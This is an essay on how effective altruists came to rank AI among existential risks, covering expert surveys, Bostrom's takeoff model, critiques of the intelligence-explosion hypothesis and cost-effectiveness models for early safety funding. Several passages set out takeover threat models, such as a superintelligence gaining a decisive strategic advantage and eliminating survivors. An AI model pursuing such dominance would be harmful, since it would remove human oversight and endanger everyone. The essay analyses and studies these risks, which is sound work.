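In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Its topics included nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology (Oxford Martin School, *Conference*, 2008). In an informal survey, participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, some of which appear below.

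| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons built with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |

AI tied for first place with nanotechnology. On these figures alone, nanotechnology had an equal claim to be a leading cause for effective altruists, but it never became one.

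AI does stand out in that participants' median estimate was the same for the chance of it killing a billion people and the chance of it killing everyone. They thought an engineered pandemic much more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone. Participants apparently expected that a superintelligent machine that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. This is the important difference between the two risks for a donor who agrees with Parfit that the last 1 per cent of deaths matter most.

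Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not say how many people had replied. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most people do. Even they disagreed about what to do about AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, and others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands first. EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* reported that Bostrom ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse high among the risks for the near and medium term.

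### What AI researchers expected

Four years later, Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at the same institute, put similar questions to people who worked on AI or wrote about it. Ord and Sandberg helped with the wording. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they invited four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Two were attendees of conferences that one or both of them had organised, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other a joint event on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the hundred most cited living authors in the field.

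The survey used the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid more loaded terms, and defined it as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to exist. Assuming that it would exist at some point, they then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

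| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

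Müller and Bostrom reported, based on the last question, that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is the sum of 13 per cent for "on balance bad" and the 18 per cent for catastrophe. Both figures are means, which a few very pessimistic answers can raise.

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and they were much more pessimistic than the other two groups. The most cited authors, the group closest to what most readers would call experts, put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent. Only 29 of them answered, and the invitation had said that the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at Müller's conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more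 answers, too few to show whether the people who did not reply held different views.

The average dates also leave out the 28 people who ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the machine would be 90 per cent likely. At a 2006 meeting to mark fifty years of AI research, 82 per cent of 123 people thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two sets of answers.

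Still, 8 per cent is high enough that a donor who cares about extinction has good reason to look further if leading researchers give it roughly those odds, even if the true average was 4 or 16. When she compares AI with engineered pandemics, however, a difference of a factor of two or three can change which risk ranks higher. The two surveys do not help her much with that comparison, because Müller and Bostrom asked about the long run, assuming that advanced AI arrives, while the 2008 participants were guessing about the years before 2100.

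### How well anyone had predicted AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong, one of the institute's AI safety researchers, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked how such forecasts had fared. They used a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They had expected the forecasts to be poor because people become good at predicting when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. The kind of work remaining also matters. A project that needs only money and effort is fairly easy to schedule, but one that needs a new idea is hard to date, just as mathematicians seldom say when they expect a theorem to be proved.

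Over a third of the predicted dates for AI fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This partly supports the common joke that AI is always twenty years away. The evidence did not support another popular theory, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths so that it can save them.

The most quoted result, that experts did no better than amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so the same people appeared as both experts and non-experts. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. People working on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54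 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. This difference matters for the later survey too, because two-fifths of its replies came from the AGI conference.

The correction does not make the forecasts reliable. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about when AI will arrive. This undermines confident predictions that it won't arrive this century as much as confident predictions that it will arrive in 2040.

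Researchers now have larger surveys. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, was broadly right. When Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, they invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. Researchers with no connection to Bostrom's conferences therefore gave an answer close to that of his most cited authors, though people worried about AI may still be more likely to answer a survey about it.

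### What *Superintelligence* added

Surveys can show that people are worried, but they don't give reasons to worry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to explain how a machine about as capable as a person could lead, perhaps quickly, to a machine that nobody could control.

His account of the speed depends on a simple fraction:

**rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

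The rate at which a system's intelligence grows is modelled as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. Once the system does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

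Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve once it was near human level. For example, a system that had read a small library could read a much larger one, and programmers could simplify a working simulation of a brain so that it ran faster. He thought progress from human level to superintelligence would very probably take between minutes and a few years.

Speed mattered because rapid progress could give one project or machine what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If two projects are six months apart and capability doubles every two years, the leader is 19 per cent ahead and the follower can still compete. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 67 million times ahead. In the second case, there might be nobody able to stop the first system if its goals turned out to be wrong, and no chance to learn from the mistake. This offered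 an explanation for the odd pattern in the 2008 survey, because a machine with a decisive advantage and a reason to prevent resistance might hunt down survivors, which a virus does not do.

The book also offered a way to compare AI with other dangers. Bostrom had long held that the risk from nature must be small, because our species has survived it for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of destroying us in each century, the odds of lasting that long would be worse than one in 500 million. The argument needs some adjustment because only survivors can look back, a problem he and Tegmark had also found in the argument about particle colliders. Asteroids and volcanoes still look like minor threats to our survival, but having survived them is no evidence that we would survive a machine or a virus that nobody has made before.

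For other new technologies, Bostrom relied on his idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. A safe superintelligence could help us deal with nanotechnology, whereas mastering nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. He therefore thought it better, other things being equal, to face superintelligence first. Other risks still matter, even if getting AI right would solve them too. The argument implies that a good outcome from AI would be extremely valuable, which is a reason to prevent anything that might end humanity before then. If AI has a 90 per cent chance of going well, preventing a plague that would kill everyone beforehand is worth roughly nine-tenths as much as preventing an AI catastrophe.

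### Where Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead placed AI

Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead do not seem to have published a ranking of AI against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change before *Superintelligence* came out. The surviving statements are vaguer. Beckstead's 2013 essay with Singer and Wage did not name AI. He later advised treating AI as a source of lasting lock-in, which described the kind of danger it posed but not its size. Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead's joint 2014 report on unprecedented technological risks discussed AI alongside synthetic biology, geoengineering and new methods of manufacturing.

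People who listed much the same risks could still emphasize different ones. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact Executive Summary* included AI among its twelve risks, but the foundation named climate change, other environmental damage and political violence as its particular concerns.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in ten for AI that does not share our goals, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These were his own judgements, published six years after Bostrom's book, so they cannot show what he thought in 2009 or 2013. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he stressed that the AI figure included futures in which people survived under machines that did not value them, as well as extinction.

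By then some of his reasons had shifted. AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, but safety research had gone worse than he expected. He took some comfort from the success of language models, which learn by predicting text. He most feared an agent ruthlessly pursuing a single goal, and a language model was not obviously an agent. It had also absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. But he added that developers were already letting people build agents out of these models, which could bring the danger back.

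### Whether intelligence would explode

Bostrom's case for a sudden, decisive lead depends on his assumptions about growth in machine intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that they will then improve themselves until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and then approaches infinity. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population that fitted the trend at the time but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

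His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research yielded over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the research behind them became eighteen times less productive, and the industry compensated with far more money and people.

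Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making the rest instantaneous makes it only ten times faster. New factories and power supplies take time to build, however clever their designer. Intelligence also does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance.

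The evidence about research productivity seems right, but it concerns only the denominator of Bostrom's fraction, recalcitrance, which it shows tends to rise. If machines can do research, optimisation power rises too, because they can be copied in a way the chip industry's engineers could not. Whether AI improves faster and faster then depends on which of the two rises more quickly.

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author discuss this point in a paper they introduced on the movement's forum as *rebooting the singularity*. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. In the comments, the co-author asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. The co-author argued that the copies would start with identical ideas but could retrain, and that a company hiring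 ordinary engineers instead would soon run out of people as good as her. A critic replied that a company of Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement. Neither the co-author nor the critic had evidence about how a thousand copies of a good AI researcher would perform, nor did Bostrom in 2014.

Thorstad's appeal to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is less persuasive. When the hosts of a bioethics podcast asked him what makes a claim extraordinary, he answered that he just meant implausible, and that "we're mostly back to priors" (Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*). A reader who does not already find an intelligence explosion implausible can therefore set the rule aside. Thorstad also softened one criticism. The abstract of his 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "implausible",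 while the published version calls them "undersupported". The second claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to show that Bostrom had not justified his confidence in a fast takeoff.

Doubt about an intelligence explosion is not enough to remove AI from the list of existential risks, because AI could be dangerous without one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, holding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Slower growth would give people more time to notice mistakes and rival projects more time to catch up. This would lower the probability of catastrophe, though nobody can say by how much.

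By October 2026 AI systems could write large amounts of working software, produce new mathematics and help to develop their own successors. The median date of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey looks much more plausible than it did in 2013, and the view that machines would never do most skilled work looks weaker. Companies have also built the agents that worried Ord. But Thorstad never denied that growth can be fast for a while, so a period of rapid progress is compatible with his argument. No system has yet gained anything like a decisive advantage, and people still disagree about whether one could as much as they did when Bostrom's book came out.

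### Engineered pandemics

In the same podcast, Thorstad criticised more broadly how effective altruists choose which risks to focus on, calling the pattern "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers examined asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and climate change, and found it hard to see how any of them would kill everyone. He says effective altruists then moved their concern to AI and engineered pandemics, where there was little evidence to examine, instead of concluding that the total risk was low.

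Pierson and Gibert replied that this could be reasonable, because if the measurable risks turn out to be small, any serious risk must be among those that are hard to measure. Thorstad agreed, but only for someone who already had reason to believe that the total risk was high. Anyone else should become less worried overall each time a danger turns out to be small.

That is good advice for someone whose main evidence is the 19 per cent total from the 2008 survey. But Bostrom gave a specific reason to worry about AI, that it might be an intelligent adversary, and the low risk from asteroids has no bearing on whether he was right. It also has no bearing on the risk from a laboratory that can design a virus to spread in ways natural ones do not. Thorstad bases his doubts about pandemics on the record of natural ones. He knows of only one mammal that a pandemic has driven to extinction, a species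 of rat on a single island, and humans are far more widespread and can make vaccines. When he asked effective altruists for a detailed account of how an engineered disease could cause human extinction, they told him that publishing one would be dangerous. They may be right, but without such an account donors cannot check whether the risk is real.

Work on pandemics would have been easier to justify in other ways, because a disease that kills a hundred million people is a disaster on any moral view, and there were precedents for one. Effective altruists warned about pandemics before Covid-19, and even Thorstad praises them for it.

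The published estimates put AI ahead, but not by much. The 2008 medians were 5 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic, and Ord's later estimates were one in ten and one in 30. Differences in how much a donation would reduce each risk can easily outweigh a lead of that size. Suppose, using Ord's figures, that a donor's money could remove either 1 per cent of the risk from AI or 4 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics. Spending it on AI would cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000, while spending it on pandemics would cut it by one in 750. She should therefore choose pandemics, even though she thinks AI is three times as dangerous.

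## Whether early work on AI safety could help

A donor who thought AI was the greatest danger still had to ask whether anyone could do anything about it yet. In 2014 nobody knew how to build the kind of machine that worried Bostrom, and the median date for it in his survey with Müller was 2040. Research on making such a machine safe might have been as premature as writing safety rules for aircraft in 1850. Ord and Cotton-Barratt both tried to estimate the value of such early work, and the Global Priorities Project published their attempts.

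### Ord on when to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) imagined someone who spends ten years looking for ways to make self-improving AI safe. She might then discover that AI was not the main danger, or that she had picked the wrong part of the problem. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Ord called this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so an hour of work is worth more the later it is done, other things being equal.

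But some kinds of work are more useful when done early. A movement should find out whether it is training the wrong specialists before it has trained many. A person who studies or learns to manage her time early has longer to benefit. A donor's savings, growing at a few per cent a year, would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. The returns to recruiting grow faster still, because some recruits bring in others. Ord thought that an hour spent on recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grew too quickly might change its values or collapse.

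Ord's remaining reason for starting early was serial depth. Deep research may have stages that must be done in order, however many people work on it, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this reason. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, which is little reason to begin in 2014 on a problem due in 2040.

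Using the survey's median dates, he put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. He thought it quite plausible that specific technical research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as the same work done later. If both guesses were right, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of technical research. On this view, career advice should change over the decades, from building the movement, to acquiring flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work.

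Ord allowed some exceptions. He thought a little early research might show whether the danger was real, win over academics, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to retain its members. In each case he valued the research for its effect on later work. A reader on the movement's forum replied that research is hard to separate from that effect, because interesting research attracts people who want to do more of it. The reader argued that a movement that puts off research and talks about it instead will attract people who like to talk, and may break up before the research begins.

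Ord's argument also relies heavily on a median date for dangerous AI. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance that it arrives earlier, and a plan that leaves technical work to the 2030s would not help if dangerous AI arrived in 2025.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Ord compared kinds of work without estimating how likely any of it was to succeed. Cotton-Barratt addressed that question the same year in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but people can estimate the cost. Nobody could say to within a factor of ten what it would cost to build a working fusion reactor or to write a concrete description of human values, which a designer of safe AI might need.

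Cotton-Barratt assumed that each such problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the problem completely. His model is for cases where we know very little about *D*. As a rough test, he suggested that there should be no more than a 30 per cent chance that *D* lies between any given figure and ten times that figure.

Someone that ignorant can treat every doubling of the cost as equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. In other words, she spreads *D* evenly on a logarithmic scale, between a lowest plausible cost *x* and a highest plausible cost *y*. The chance that a total of *z* is enough is the share of the scale that *z* has covered:

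**chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Differentiating with respect to *z* gives the gain from one more pound:

**gain from an extra pound = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))**

The gain from each extra pound falls in inverse proportion to the total already spent. Each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, but doubling £500 million costs a hundred times as much as doubling £5 million.

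Suppose that a solution to AI safety would cost somewhere between £1 million and £10 billion. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, and ln(10,000) is about 9.2. If researchers have spent £5 million, another £1 million adds:

**ln(6/5) ÷ ln(10,000) = 0.18 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 0.02**

That is a gain of 2 percentage points. If researchers have already spent £500 million, the same gift adds about 0.02 percentage points. Both figures are estimates made before the work starts. If researchers spend the money and fail, they rule out the cheap solutions. The remaining probability is then spread over a shorter range of costs, so the estimated gain from each further pound is slightly larger.

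| Already spent | Gain from £1 million, judged in advance | Gain after spending that much and failing | The same, if the problem had an even chance of being insoluble |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 2.0 points | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| £50 million | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| £500 million | 0.02 points | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |

The last column includes the possibility that no amount of money will solve the problem. Failure is then evidence both that the problem is hard and that it may be impossible. After £500 million has been spent without success, the chance that a solution exists has fallen from a half to about a quarter.

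The result depends much less on the highest plausible cost than one might expect. Raising that cost from £10 billion to £1 trillion lowers the gain at £5 million from 2 points to 1.3. The result does depend a good deal on the claim that a solution might be cheap. The example implies a 17 per cent chance that the first £5 million would have been enough, which few people who had worked on AI safety would have accepted. Cotton-Barratt listed similar cases in which his assumption fails, such as when a project includes a large, predictable chunk of work that nobody can skip, or when a slow but certain method limits the cost. He also considered the Pareto distribution, which two other researchers had proposed for the difficulty of building general AI. With it, the gain is still proportional to 1/*z*, so his main result holds.

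Readers on LessWrong objected to the threshold, and he agreed that treating success as all-or-nothing was not always a good model. Half a cure for a disease may be worthless, but a method that makes dangerous AI behaviour less common without ruling it out could still prevent a catastrophe if AI systems turn out to be fairly easy to control.

### If somebody else would solve it

In December, Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turned from the chance of success to its value. If other people are working on a problem and will eventually solve it, a donor's gift only brings the solution forward. When a field spends *R* pounds a year, one more pound brings it forward by roughly 1/*R* of a year. He assumed that the field's budget grows steadily and that the benefit is worth the same in present terms whenever it arrives, and got a formula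 for quick estimates:

**benefit per pound = *p* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))**

*B* is the annual benefit of having the solution, and *p* is the chance of finding it by the time total spending reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion, he guessed an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached a hundred times the amount spent so far. On these guesses, each dollar of research was worth about $22 to society.

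GiveWell and 80,000 Hours had been choosing causes by informally assessing their scale, neglectedness and tractability. In the formula, *B* is the scale, 1/*R* is the neglectedness, and *p*/ln(*y*/*z*) is the tractability. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability usually matters least. Unless a problem is probably impossible, or certainly far from solution, the logarithm keeps this term from changing the answer by much more than a factor of ten. This strengthened the case for AI safety, which was strong on scale and neglectedness but had almost no evidence of tractability.

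He also took the match with the three informal factors as some evidence that they were sound. A later forum post, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, gives a reason to doubt this. If the factors are defined carefully enough, their product equals the value of extra resources whatever the true relation between spending and success, so the three-factor method is correct by definition and predicts nothing. Cotton-Barratt's formula makes predictions only because it assumes that difficulty is spread over a logarithmic scale.

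The fusion formula suits AI safety badly in one respect. If fusion arrives a year late, the world loses a year of cheap energy, but a safety method that arrives a year after a dangerous machine may be useless, and one that arrives ten years early may be no better than one that arrives just in time. Success depends on whether enough total work is done by the deadline. If researchers have spent £5 million so far and will have spent £500 million by the time dangerous AI arrives, a donor in 2014 should expect her £1 million to add a few hundredths of a percentage point to the chance of success, not 2 points. The small size of the field in 2014 was therefore not a strong reason to give unless the field was going to stay small.

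### AI soon or AI later

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this point against part of Ord's conclusion. He compared AI that comes within twenty years with AI that comes in the fifty years after that, which almost everyone thought much more likely. If AI comes before 2035, hardly anyone will have had time to work on its safety except those already working on safety. Many more people will have had time if it comes later, and most of them will be richer and better informed.

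He compared an extra unit of work on the two problems by multiplying three ratios, and asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each. The median answers were 0.22 for the probability of AI soon relative to AI later, 1.5 for how relevant present work would be to each, and 10 for how much more work the later problem would eventually receive:

**0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3**

Work on the unlikely early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable. This model assumes that research today has no effect on the amount of future research. Cotton-Barratt made the opposite assumption in a second model, in which adding 1 per cent to the work done so far adds 1 per cent to all future work. The researchers thought the later scenario had already received about three times as much attention, so the comparison became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on the later scenario was about 1.5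 times as valuable as work on the early one.

He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two and concluded, weakly, that people should pay more attention to early scenarios. The evidence supports only a weak conclusion, because only five people answered most of the questions and they disagreed widely. The first model gives 0.1 with the lowest answer to every question and about 150 with the highest. The firmer finding is that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other, so the movement should do some of both. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people may avoid preparing for early AI even when the gamble is a good one, because if AI does not arrive early, someone who has prepared for twenty years will probably seem to have wasted them.

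The paper took the value of AI safety for granted. Cotton-Barratt wrote that nobody had a good sense of how to trade existential risk against more ordinary benefits, so he compared only different ways of reducing it. His model can still supply the number that the donor with £1 million was missing. Suppose that £500 million of work will be done by the deadline, so that her gift adds 0.02 of a percentage point to the chance of solving the problem if it is soluble. Say that there is a one-in-ten chance that it is, and that AI has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity unless somebody solves it. Finally, divide by ten for Ord's nearsightedness:

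**0.0002 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷**

If the catastrophe would otherwise have happened within the lifetimes of the seven billion people then alive, reducing its probability by one in ten million would save 700 of them in expectation. Health charities would have saved 300 people with the same money. On these figures, AI safety work saves more lives even if future generations are not counted.

But each of the four factors is a guess, and a sceptic who divides each by three gets about nine lives. The calculation also has no term for research that does harm. The logarithm shows that not knowing how hard the problem is doesn't justify expecting nothing from early work, but it doesn't help a donor judge whether the people she would fund are working on the right problem.

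### Advice to the British government

Ord's argument favoured work that would improve later decisions, and advising a government fits that description. In 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser devoted his annual report to innovation and risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) is its tenth chapter.

They discussed engineered pathogens first and AI second, and left geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, to a case study by two Cambridge researchers. On pathogens they could cite experiments. In 2001 Australian scientists altered mousepox, a virus normally harmless to mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed 60 per cent even of mice immune to the original. Two years later another team raised that to 100 per cent, though it also found treatments.

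There were no experiments for AI, and Beckstead and Ord gave it more space than pathogens mainly because they had to sort through conflicting opinions. They reported that the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, describing this as the median respondent's view although it was an average. They told readers not to take the figure at face value, partly because skill at building AI is different from skill at forecasting its effects.

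Beckstead and Ord contrasted the survey with a panel that the main American association of AI researchers had convened in 2009. Its members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, and wanted to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord complained that the panel had given no reasons and included nobody who was worried. They concluded only that it was "impossible to rule out" a genuine risk.

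Their requests were correspondingly modest. They asked the government to investigate further and to include long-term risks from AI when it looked ahead for new threats, but they did not propose regulating AI. They wrote that pandemics posed a greater threat at present than the new dangers they were describing. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the chapter on its website, it listed the risks as AI, biotechnology and geoengineering, in that order.

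The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), which the two wrote with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt, Bostrom and others, was longer and bolder. It put AI last of four technologies, after synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing (which would let people make weapons at home). Its section on AI warned of accidents but gave as much attention to the risk that one country or group would use advanced AI to dominate the rest.

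The brief made a simple economic case for insuring against catastrophes caused by new technology. The world produced $70 trillion a year, so with no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future production was worth more than $2,000 trillion. If new technology had a 10 per cent chance over the century of causing a catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of that value, insurance was worth at least $200 billion a year. The brief added that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, but the $200 billion estimate did not depend on this. It did depend on discounting future years, a practice Beckstead had argued against in his dissertation.

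Under some of the proposals, a government could learn more by paying scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, or by commissioning an independent review like Stern's on climate change. Others would make research safer in general, for instance by requiring risky laboratories to insure against catastrophic accidents and by giving scientists an anonymous way to report their worries. The brief then listed nine measures for the longer term. One was specifically about AI and would subsidize secure virtual environments where developers would test new systems. Several concerned disease, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

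These authors had spent years arguing that AI might end humanity, yet most of their recommendations would have done more to prevent plagues. The brief suggests this was because biology offered known organisms to detect and companies to regulate, while the authors thought many of the risks were too uncertain or distant to justify policies against a specific outcome. Ord had described this problem as nearsightedness. The authors may also have expected officials to find AI far-fetched. By 2021, Ord's recommendations were much more definite. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to Parliament called for eight units inside government departments to take charge of extreme risks, and it named AI safety first among their subjects. It closely matches a working paper that the Future of Humanity Institute (2021) published.

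### The 2015 grants

Donors funded direct research sooner than Ord's timetable required. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with dangerous technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. According to GiveWell, the institute planned to distribute $6 million of this in the first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because the money would not cover all the good proposals.

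That July, the Future of Life Institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Four of the recommended grants went to researchers at Oxford.

| Recipient | Project | Recommended sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | A research centre on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
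| Owain Evans | Teaching AI to infer what people value | $227,212 |
| Michael Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Which AI safety work to fund, and when | $119,670 |

The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) confirms that the centre received the largest grant in the programme and that three other Oxford projects won funding. The sums for Evans and Wooldridge come from Kumar's profiles, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) and *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (2016). Of the four recipients, only Wooldridge, then head of computer science, worked outside the group's institutions.

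The school linked the growth of Bostrom's institute to the success of *Superintelligence*, which Musk had endorsed. If the book helped bring in Musk's money, it is a good example of what Ord meant by growth, since a few years of one philosopher's work led to research by dozens of teams. But it also illustrates his forum critic's point, because *Superintelligence* is a detailed study of the problem itself, and nobody would have endorsed a book about the need to recruit people for such a study.

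Most of the Oxford money paid for research on strategy. The application, quoted in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), was for work on the strategic implications of AI that exceeds human abilities and on policies that might reduce the danger. Evans's project was closer to engineering. Programs that infer people's preferences from their actions are usually built on the assumption that people choose well, so they would infer that someone who procrastinates does not care about her work. Evans wanted to build programs that allowed for such lapses, then check their conclusions against people's own accounts of what they valued.

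Cotton-Barratt planned to use his grant to replace the handful of guesses in his 2015 paper with better estimates. One idea was to measure nearsightedness by looking at how people in the past had proposed to deal with future dangers, and how useful their proposals turned out to be. Kumar, who interviewed him about the project, illustrated the risk by saying that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for someone to build general AI in a completely different way. As of October 2026, the most capable AI systems are still deep neural networks, so researchers who chose to work on them in 2015 were studying the right kind of system.

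## What the charities told donors and members, 2012–2014

Before the 2015 grants, the Oxford charities had little to offer a donor who ranked AI risk first. Even so, MacAskill argued on LessWrong in the autumn of 2012 that readers who thought existential risk mattered most should consider giving to Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

### The meta-charity argument

Both organisations were meta-charities, which raise or redirect resources for other charities instead of delivering help themselves. MacAskill argued that a dollar given to Giving What We Can would bring more than a dollar to the best poverty charities, and that a dollar given to 80,000 Hours would bring more than a dollar's worth of money and working time to several causes, including existential risk.

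MacAskill had figures for Giving What We Can up to March 2012. Volunteers had put in time worth $170,000. The charity had moved $1.7 million to charities that it or GiveWell recommended, and had collected pledges of another $68 million. He made deductions for money that people would have given anyway, for members who would drop out and for gifts that would go to weaker charities. That left $8 already given and $130 in future gifts for every dollar's worth of volunteer time. The pledges had come to $400 per dollar before his deductions, which removed about two-thirds of them.

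One reader, who thought research on existential risk was the best use of money, pointed out that most of what the two charities raised went to poverty or animal welfare. The reader argued that it would be better to give directly to existential risk research if only a small part of the money raised went to that cause, or if the charities raised little more than they were given.

MacAskill replied with a survey from the previous May of 26 members of 80,000 Hours. Thirty-four per cent planned to give to existential risk and 61 per cent to global poverty. He expected a dollar given to 80,000 Hours to produce significantly more than a dollar's worth of value for reducing existential risk alone.

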